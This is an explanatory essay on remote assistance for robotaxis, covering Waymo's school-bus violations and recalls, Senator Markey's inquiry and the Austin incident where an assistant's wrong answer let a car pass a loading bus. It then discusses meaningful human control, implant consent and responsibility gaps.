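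Waymo says that its remote assistants never steer or drive. The nearest exception is its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and dealings with the police. The team can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Sometimes someone at the scene has to help. When a Waymo car got in the way of the police response to a shooting in Austin, an officer needed about 30 seconds to get in and then, with Waymo's guidance, nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage (Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026)).

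Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 mph. At the braking rate in the crossing example, a car at that speed stops in 1.8 metres, and a 0.3-second delay would add 1.3 metres. The speed limit therefore prevents most serious harm, but a child standing just in front of the bumper could still be seriously hurt.

A remote assistant who never touches a driverless car's controls can still decide whether it moves. The safety engineer Phil Koopman considers the industry's distinction between advice and driving a distraction. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that the important question is whether the car and its assistant are safe enough together.

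### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The companies replied over the next two months, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises their answers. None of the companies disclosed how often humans help its cars.

How often cars ask for help matters because it affects how many wrong answers a fleet receives. Suppose cars ask once every 50 miles and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, so they would receive 80 wrong answers a week. If they asked every 5 miles, they would receive 800. Most of these would probably do no harm, but outsiders can't estimate the risk because they know neither rate.

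The companies were more open about the delay between car and assistant. A dash means that Markey's office gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | – |
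| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard setting a limit for remote assistance. For a stationary car, these delays are small compared with the seconds an assistant needs to look at the scene and answer. The lack of worst-case figures is more worrying than the averages, because an assistant could be looking at a frozen picture without knowing it. Several companies said a car that loses contact goes to a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside.

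Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. About half of them work in the Philippines and hold a local driving licence instead of an American one. Senator Markey objects because road rules differ between countries. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that he has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and is drafting legislation.

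All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its system can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". Markey's office doubted these assurances because of what a Waymo car had done beside a school bus in Austin.

### The school-bus violations and the recall

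The first case to attract federal attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A school bus had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A Waymo car with no safety operator approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and down the other side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo said that the bus partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car, as reported in *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged that similar incidents were highly likely to have happened before.

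Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents by late November. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, Claims Journal reported. Schools in Atlanta recorded six. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while Atlanta relied on people to notice incidents, so the difference in counts does not show that the cars behaved worse in Austin.

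Waymo traced the problem to the August software release, which caused some cars to classify themselves as blocking the bus. According to Waymo's account to NHTSA, the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, engineers identified the fault in October while examining a rise in such events, and the company released a correction in stages during November. On 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass stopped buses, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, which the company filed on 10 December.

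By then there were signs that the correction was incomplete. The district reported five violations in November after an update that was supposed to resolve the issue (Shepardson, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). Some of those cars may not yet have received the new software, but that no longer explained the violations by 1 December, when the district counted its 20th citation of the school year (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

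The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure they would obey the law. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend service, saying it believed its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

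### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central barrier, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

The NTSB used video to reconstruct what followed. Three vehicles drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its two stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it also passed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

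Two days later, another incident in Austin involved a bus on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB is investigating both incidents, along with the district's earlier reports, but has not yet determined a probable cause. The agency can only recommend changes. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

NHTSA opened its query on 6 November 2026 and can seek a further recall. The query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025, and the agency will examine what caused them.

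Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is confidential, but the public figures give a rough minimum. At least 14 of Austin's 19 violations came before the November fix. If NHTSA counted all of these, at least 15 incidents must have come after the fix, because most of those it counted did. The fix therefore did not end the violations. It may still have made them rarer, because the faulty release was in wide use for only two months and much more time has passed since then.

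Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where cameras would probably have caught a violation. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the car and the police to act.

Waymo has said that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, but Koopman's rough calculation early in 2026 suggested that the cars broke the law there perhaps ten times as often. Nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encounter, so neither claim can be checked. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as the drivers of the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street did.

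### Why the answer may have been wrong

The NTSB has established what query the car sent, how the assistant answered and what the car then did. It has not said what the assistant could see or how long the answer took, so any explanation is still a guess.

One possible explanation is that the remote assistant did not have a clear view of the bus's signals. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so someone glancing at the video, or watching a feed that drops frames, might miss them. The stop arms would still have been out, but they could have been small or blurred on a screen. According to The Independent, Waymo has since worked with the Austin school district to collect data on light patterns. This suggests that the software has difficulty interpreting the lights, but not that the assistant did.

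The wording of the question could also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and the answer is "No" if either condition is false. Someone in a hurry could even take "active signals" to mean turn signals. The assistant is also asked only for an observation, without being told what will follow from the answer. An assistant who was asked "may I drive past this bus?" might have looked for longer.

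Delay is a less likely cause. The median delay for Waymo's American assistants is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. Delay would explain the answer only if the feed was several seconds old and showed the scene before the arms came out. Waymo's published medians don't rule that out.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence. The lack of one is a weaker explanation for the error because the assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences concerns its overseas staff. For the same reason, bringing all the jobs back to the United States would not have prevented the error. Waymo has not made public how it trains assistants to recognise a loading school bus.

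The other traffic may have misled the assistant too. Four vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant answered, and people often judge what is allowed by what others do. Shepardson reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

### Why the car did not reject the advice

The companies' assurance is believable for some kinds of advice. If an assistant proposes a path that runs through a parked van, the car's sensors detect the van and its software can reject the path. The newsletter Changing Lanes defends remote assistance on these grounds, noting that a car can also request advice again or stay where it is.

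A car is less able to check a remote answer when its question is about what something on the road means. The car asked about the bus because its software had not settled the matter, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. This safeguard is therefore weakest when the car most needs advice. According to Waymo's recall report, the sensors that detect people kept working while cars passed buses. That lowers the chance of hitting a child the sensors can detect, but not the chance of hitting one hidden behind the bus.

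The November correction may not have helped either, because it applies to buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, and the assistant had just said that the signals were not active.

How much weight an answer deserves depends on what the car already believes. Let p be the software's estimate, before it asks, that the signals are active. Let e be the chance that an assistant wrongly says "No" when they are active, and c the chance of a correct "No" when they are not. After one "No", the probability that the signals are active is

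p·e / [p·e + (1 − p)·c].

The table uses made-up but generous figures, with assistants who are right 98% of the time. The last column assumes that a tenth of their errors have a shared cause, as in the earlier example of two pedestrian detectors.

| Estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two, independent errors | After two, some shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
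| 90% | 16% | 0.4% | 2% |

If a car's software put the probability that the bus was loading at 90%, it should therefore lower that to about one in six after a good assistant answers "No". Waymo has not published what its software estimated on East Oltorf Street or how the software combined that estimate with the assistant's answer.

The car should move only if the probability that the bus is loading is low enough, and how low is a value judgement. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the probability should be below about 0.1%. In the table, it falls that low only when the car's initial estimate is 50% and the car receives two independent answers.

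### A second check, or waiting

The simplest remedy is to ask a second assistant whenever the first answers "No", since a wrong "Yes" only prolongs the stop. However, two people who see the same blurred video and the same ambiguous question will often make the same mistake. Separate questions about the lights and the stop arm, with "can't tell" allowed as an answer, would probably help more. So would a source of information that doesn't depend on the car's cameras. Koopman mentions online apps that track school buses, which could alert the car to a bus on its route but not show whether the stop arm was out.

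Another design would make the car wait by default until the stop arm folded in or the bus drove off, and an assistant could not shorten the wait. This suits school buses because the wait normally ends within a minute or two. It would work badly for a bus parked with a broken arm, so the design would need a time limit, after which the car would look for another route or a staff member would inspect the scene more thoroughly.

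Waiting for a remote assistant can cause serious problems when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to California's utilities regulator that requests surged at about 5 pm and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended service an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary traffic caused some of these. Emergency workers had to move two of the cars.

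A staffing level that is enough for an ordinary day can fail when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once. Requiring two answers for every request would double the workload during such a surge. Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars the context they lacked, and an alert warns staff when requests about unlit traffic signals suddenly increase.

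Waiting by default would also have to cover more than school buses. On 30 November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because they could fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Unlike a school bus's stop arm, an officer's raised hand may drop for a moment without meaning "go", so a rule for when to stop waiting is harder to write.

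The Austin district's proposal would keep the cars off the road while buses are loading, which would stop them from passing a loading bus even if neither their recognition nor the remote assistants' answers improved. Human drivers would make those trips instead, however, and Waymo's record suggests that they would have more injury crashes per mile. Keeping the cars away only from streets with a bus stop, for the few minutes of loading, would preserve most of the service, but Waymo would need reliable bus schedules from every district in which it operates.

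## Meaningful human control of vehicles and implants

Touching the controls is a poor measure of who controls an automated system. In Austin, a remote assistant more than a thousand miles away gave a car a wrong answer that caused it to start moving. In Trent Victor's test-track study, drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it with their hands on the wheel.

Philosophers have proposed a different measure, meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 popularised it from 2013. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) explains that one premise was that some forms of control are not meaningful. For example, someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

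### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

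Tracking depends on what the system would do if circumstances were different. A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury would stand lower in a colder room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast the thermometer with an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It classified its pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A pedestrian detector that relied on the stripes of a crossing could likewise pass a test without responding to the reason for braking, which is that a person is in the road.

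Tracing extends the way people judge a drunk driver. By the time of the crash the driver may be incapable of controlling the car, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Responsibility for a driverless car can similarly trace back to people who approved its software months earlier. However, the same person must both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for it. Nobody meets this condition in an example imagined by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

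Neither condition requires a person to be operating the controls, because people can exercise control in advance. A car that always stops for a school bus's stop arm responds to the reasons lawmakers had for the rule, even with nobody on board. Planners can also change the surroundings. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, a separate lane can keep the car under control by ensuring it never meets them. But satisfying both conditions doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, and is to blame for the result.

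### Whose reasons a car should follow

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the tracking condition to cars that switch between manual and automated driving. It ranks reasons by how directly they shape the car's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake now shapes it more directly than a plan to get home safely, which in turn shapes it more directly than a society's traffic laws.

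Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have slowed if he had pressed the brake, so it responded to his most immediate intentions. It also responded to his decision to let it drive. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car was not designed to act on that intention when he stopped supervising it. It did not detect the lorry, and when he ignored repeated warnings, it did not slow down and stop at the roadside. They call this a control gap.

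Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can.
- People and the system have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge.
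- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibilities.
- Anyone investigating an outcome can follow it back to human decisions, and the people who make those decisions know at the time that they are responsible for them.

The Austin school district in effect proposed a moral limit of this kind when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. The district doubted that the cars should drive at those times, even though they were able to.

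The requirement about ability and authority can be written as an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

Nobody should have authority over something they are unable to do, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. Level 2 driving can violate this principle. An average driver at 70 mph needs about 170 metres to take over and stop. If an obstacle that the car has missed becomes visible at 100 metres, the driver may be unable to prevent a crash, despite having full authority over the brakes and full responsibility for supervising.

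### What informed control adds

Someone can have the skill and authority to intervene but lack the information they need to do so. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) gives the example of two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. Faulty sensor readings triggered a new automatic control system that the pilots did not understand. Boeing had not told the pilots in the first crash that the system existed.

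A person has informed control of a system if they know its limits, its current state and the effect of their choice early enough to act. Knowing each of these depends on assurance evidence.

| What the person needs | Evidence that can supply it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system's limits | Miss rates for each important condition and group | An average score hides a detector's poor results at long distances |
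| Its present state | A runtime monitor with a measured detection rate | Tesla's software did not notice that glare had impaired the cameras |
| The effect of a choice | Tests of what the system does after each command or answer | An assistant answers a question about a bus's signals, and the car drives past the bus |
| Time to act | Worst-case system delays and measured human response times | Uber's test car alerted its operator a fifth of a second before impact |

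The information a person uses to control a vehicle or implant can be no more reliable than the evidence behind it. For example, a dashboard light that indicates working cameras is useful only if engineers have measured how often it stays on when the cameras are impaired.

### Drivers, assistants, passengers and safety teams

*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) applied both conditions to supervising drivers, using interviews with 99 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Users who discussed responsibility generally accepted it, and one expected to lose in court if they blamed the car. But several paid less attention on familiar motorways. One described a car that stayed in a turning lane and drove straight on, and another said that sunlight had blinded a camera. Suryana concluded that the two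 systems "do not fully satisfy" the conditions. The interviews show that drivers can accept responsibility without having the attention or information to act on it. They can't show how common these failures are, because the interviewees came largely from Tesla interest groups and described their own behaviour.

A remote assistant usually has more time, because the car waits for an answer. The assistant has informed control only if the question includes what the car will do next and the video is clearly marked when it is out of date. If the company provides neither, it should bear most of the responsibility for a wrong answer.

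Robotaxi passengers choose the destination and can usually ask the car to pull over. They know almost nothing about the software's limits, but that is acceptable if they have no duty to supervise it and someone else satisfies the tracing condition. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this principle even to a person in the driver's seat. Once the relevant parts are in force, that person will generally be immune from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself, and a company will be responsible instead.

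The manufacturer's safety team comes closest to informed control. It can see the test results, has days or weeks to consider them, and may be able to delay a release or restrict where the cars drive. It has real control only if managers let it stop a release and its evidence covers the conditions that matter. A safety case can record who accepted which risk and why, which investigators need to know to trace a crash to a decision. When a company keeps that record confidential, as Tesla did with its Cybercab file, outsiders cannot check whether it contains this information.

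### Who controls an implant

Control of an implant is divided between the patient, the clinician and the manufacturer. The table gives typical arrangements, which vary by model.

| | Defibrillator | Adaptive brain stimulator | Heart monitor with an AI filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient can see | Little beyond alarms and connection status | Whether stimulation is on, and the battery level | Whether the monitor is sending data |
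| Patient can change | Usually nothing | On or off, and sometimes a choice of programs | Can mark when symptoms occur |
| Clinician sets | Heart rates and waiting times for treatment, and whether shocks are on | The mode, the thresholds and the range of current | Which rhythms the monitor records |
| Manufacturer can change | The implant's software, usually through a clinic visit | The implant's software and the functions it offers | The filter on its server, without contacting the implant |

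Patients have limited control over their brain stimulators, even with an on-off switch. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner et al., 2021) reports that patients can turn stimulation off for a medical procedure or in an emergency, but guidelines advise leaving it on constantly for Parkinson's disease. The clinical team adjusts the settings at appointments, relying on what the patient tells them. A patient with an adaptive stimulator may feel that symptoms have changed without knowing whether the device has just changed the current. The patient can report the problem, but the device's ten-minute averages may be too coarse to show the cause.

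The limits on the stimulator's current would still work if a learned classifier replaced its thresholds, so the clinician can keep control without understanding every decision the device makes. Such limits are less useful for a defibrillator, because a shock strong enough to stop a lethal rhythm is also painful when the patient doesn't need it.

People with defibrillators cannot refuse an individual shock, but they can ask a clinician to turn shocks off. The Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body, advised in 2010 that clinicians should respect such a request even if the patient is likely to die as a result. Patients can make the request only if they know about the option. In 2004 Nathan Goldstein and colleagues published interviews with relatives of 100 people who had died with a defibrillator. Clinicians had discussed turning off the shocks in only 27 cases, and eight patients had received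 a shock in the minutes before death. Practice may have improved since then, but these patients had a means of control and lacked the information to use it.

### What people with brain devices report

In the first human trial of NeuroVista's seizure-warning system, 15 people in Melbourne with severe epilepsy received electrodes on the surface of the brain. Software trained on each person's recordings estimated the risk of a seizure, and coloured lights on a portable unit showed whether the risk was high, moderate or low. The system gave no treatment, so the patient had to decide what to do after a warning. In 2013 Mark Cook and colleagues reported that the system had performed well enough for the warnings to be turned on for 10 of the 15.

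Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the participants. Some had gained confidence and felt more in control of their lives. Others described distress, a loss of control and a feeling that they were no longer themselves. Six interviews are too few to establish how common either reaction is. They do show that a warning can increase a person's sense of control but can also reduce it, a harm that accuracy figures alone would not have revealed.

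Patients may care more about controlling their symptoms than about controlling the device. Merner and colleagues interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery for brain stimulation and again three and six months after it. Over that time, they felt more in control of their lives and became less interested in controlling the stimulator themselves. They had conventional stimulators, so patients whose devices adjust the current automatically might feel differently.

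The evidence from people with adaptive devices is limited but somewhat reassuring. In 2023 Tobias Haeusermann and colleagues reported on 12 epilepsy patients with a responsive stimulator and on their caregivers. The participants generally did not attribute changes in personality or self-perception to the device. The device's stored recordings also helped patients and clinicians discuss the illness.

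Researchers have been more worried. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the 23 researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One expected automatic adjustment to be more troubling in psychiatric treatment, because people regard mood, unlike a tremor, as part of who they are. These predictions about patients are weaker evidence than patients' own accounts, but few patients have yet lived with an adaptive device for mood.

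### Consent to later software

A patient agrees to an implant before surgery, but its software may change many times afterwards. One way to judge which changes the original consent can cover is to apply a legal test for consent to treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.

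In 2017 Abbott released a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Installing it took a clinic visit and about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Based on earlier updates, Abbott put the risk of a complete loss of function at 0.003%, or about

0.00003 × 465,000 ≈ 14 people

if everyone had the update. That risk is material to someone whose heart does not beat reliably without a pacemaker, and so is the risk of leaving the security weakness in place. Consent given years earlier could not have covered a choice between two risks that nobody had yet described. The FDA advised patients and doctors to discuss the update, so patients could decide.

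General consent is easier to defend for a retrained filter on a heart monitor's server, because the update involves no physical risk and the patient has already agreed to monitoring. Before implantation, a clinician could explain that the software will change, that its purpose will stay the same and that no version may hide more than a stated share of real alerts. A predetermined change control plan could supply those limits. Authorising the plan settles what the manufacturer must submit to the FDA, but it does not establish what the patient has agreed to. If a new version exceeded the promised limit, the original consent would not cover it.

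Turning on adaptive stimulation in an existing implant needs new consent, just as it needed a new application to the FDA. Participants in the main trial could try the adaptive modes and go back to constant stimulation, so their later choice was much better informed than any decision before surgery could have been.

Original consent can therefore cover updates that keep the purpose, treatment range and risk within limits the patient was told about. Patients must be able to refuse updates that go beyond those limits. They have little choice if the only alternative is surgery to remove the implant, so manufacturers should let them keep the old version or a fixed mode for as long as it is safe.

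A patient may also want to keep a device that the manufacturer can no longer support. NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and the trial participants had their implants removed. One of them, Rita Leggett, had tried to keep hers and experienced its removal as losing part of herself. The table in a 2024 review, *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, lists only one study specifically about leaving brain-device research, based on 16 interviews.

 

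In that study, Lauren Sankary and colleagues asked former trial participants how they had decided whether to keep their devices.

### When nobody could have predicted the harm

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. If a machine keeps learning in use, its maker and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame either for the harm it causes.

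The argument applies less directly to most current cars and implants, because engineers fix the network's weights before release and can test that version. The network may still fail in ways nobody predicted, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account suggests that the company cannot blame the software, just as someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. The company chose to accept a risk when it released software it could not fully predict, and its safety case should record how large it believed that risk to be.

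This reply is weaker when careful developers had no reason to suspect the problem. The law can still make the company pay compensation without proof of fault, but paying does not explain what happened. Calvert and colleagues describe several separate gaps, including cases where nobody is to blame, where nobody can explain a decision, and where designers or users do not know their duties. They also mention the philosopher John Danaher's doubt that human responsibility is always necessary, but reply that road traffic currently depends on it.

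Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its maker much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

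The operator was watching a video and deserved blame, but that does not reduce Uber's responsibility for a design that depended on her constant attention. The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility helps to separate her responsibility from Uber's, because it limits a person's share to what they could have done with the time and information they had. It also shows why tracing requires more than naming a responsible person. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe carmakers that know the limits of their systems and of drivers, but use terms and conditions to shift responsibility to drivers.

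### Whether anyone can test for it

Critics say that meaningful human control is too vague to apply. Calvert (2025) accepts in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that the concept does not yet give explicit enough guidance for safety-critical systems. He proposes a general framework for identifying everyone who influences a system, from its operator to its regulator.

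Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system must track the reasons that justify an action, not just any reason a person has. A car that speeds because its passenger is late responds to a human reason, but the wrong one. Testers therefore need an agreed moral standard, which a framework cannot supply, before they can measure tracking. Traffic law supplies much of that standard for cars, but it doesn't settle how many needless stops are worth one avoided injury.

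Researchers can test parts of the concept experimentally, with mixed results. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people overtake traffic in a driving simulator. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. In some trials the driver and the automation steered together throughout, and in others control switched to the driver when they turned the wheel firmly enough. Drivers reacted faster when they steered with the automation.

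After each trial, the drivers rated how far they felt in control, responsible and understood by the car. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measured behaviour, but only one held. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more their steering forces and the automation's opposed each other. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, a significant link but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that feeling in control may have made drivers complacent.

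The sample was small and young, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary. But the experiment gives a good reason not to measure people's actual control by how much control they feel. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a similar mismatch in interviews with Tesla users, whose sense of safety and trust generally matched how well the car tracked their reasons, with notable exceptions.

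Investigators can currently use the two conditions to show that control failed, for example because a driver had too little time or a company did not disclose a limit, but no threshold establishes that control is sufficient. Suryana expects that nobody will ever describe a system as fully under meaningful human control. Much of this research comes from Delft University of Technology, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the conditions, so tests by independent groups would be valuable.

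### When more human control reduces safety

Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, since a self-driving car cannot be drunk. Giving a person the power to override a system prevents some errors and introduces others. Let s be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, k the share of those errors that the person corrects, and w the share of correct decisions that the person wrongly overrides. The override reduces the number of errors only if

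s × k > (1 − s) × w.

If a system is wrong once in 10,000 decisions and a person corrects 90% of its errors, the override reduces total errors only if the person wrongly overrides fewer than about one in 11,000 correct decisions. This becomes harder to achieve as the system improves. Because errors differ in severity, an override that increases total errors could still be worthwhile if it mainly prevents the worst ones.

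This is a strong argument against giving the nearest person a veto over every decision, but people can exercise meaningful control in other ways. Engineers can make a car wait until a school bus's stop arm folds in, and a clinician can cap a stimulator's current. These limits don't rely on someone making the right choice in seconds. They can still be badly chosen, so they need the same testing as any other part of the system.

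Control also serves purposes other than safety. A patient near the end of life is entitled to decide that avoiding a defibrillator's painful shocks matters more than living longer, and to have the shocks turned off even though that might mean dying sooner. A driver has no similar right to override a car's emergency braking, because the person in front of the car would bear much of the risk.
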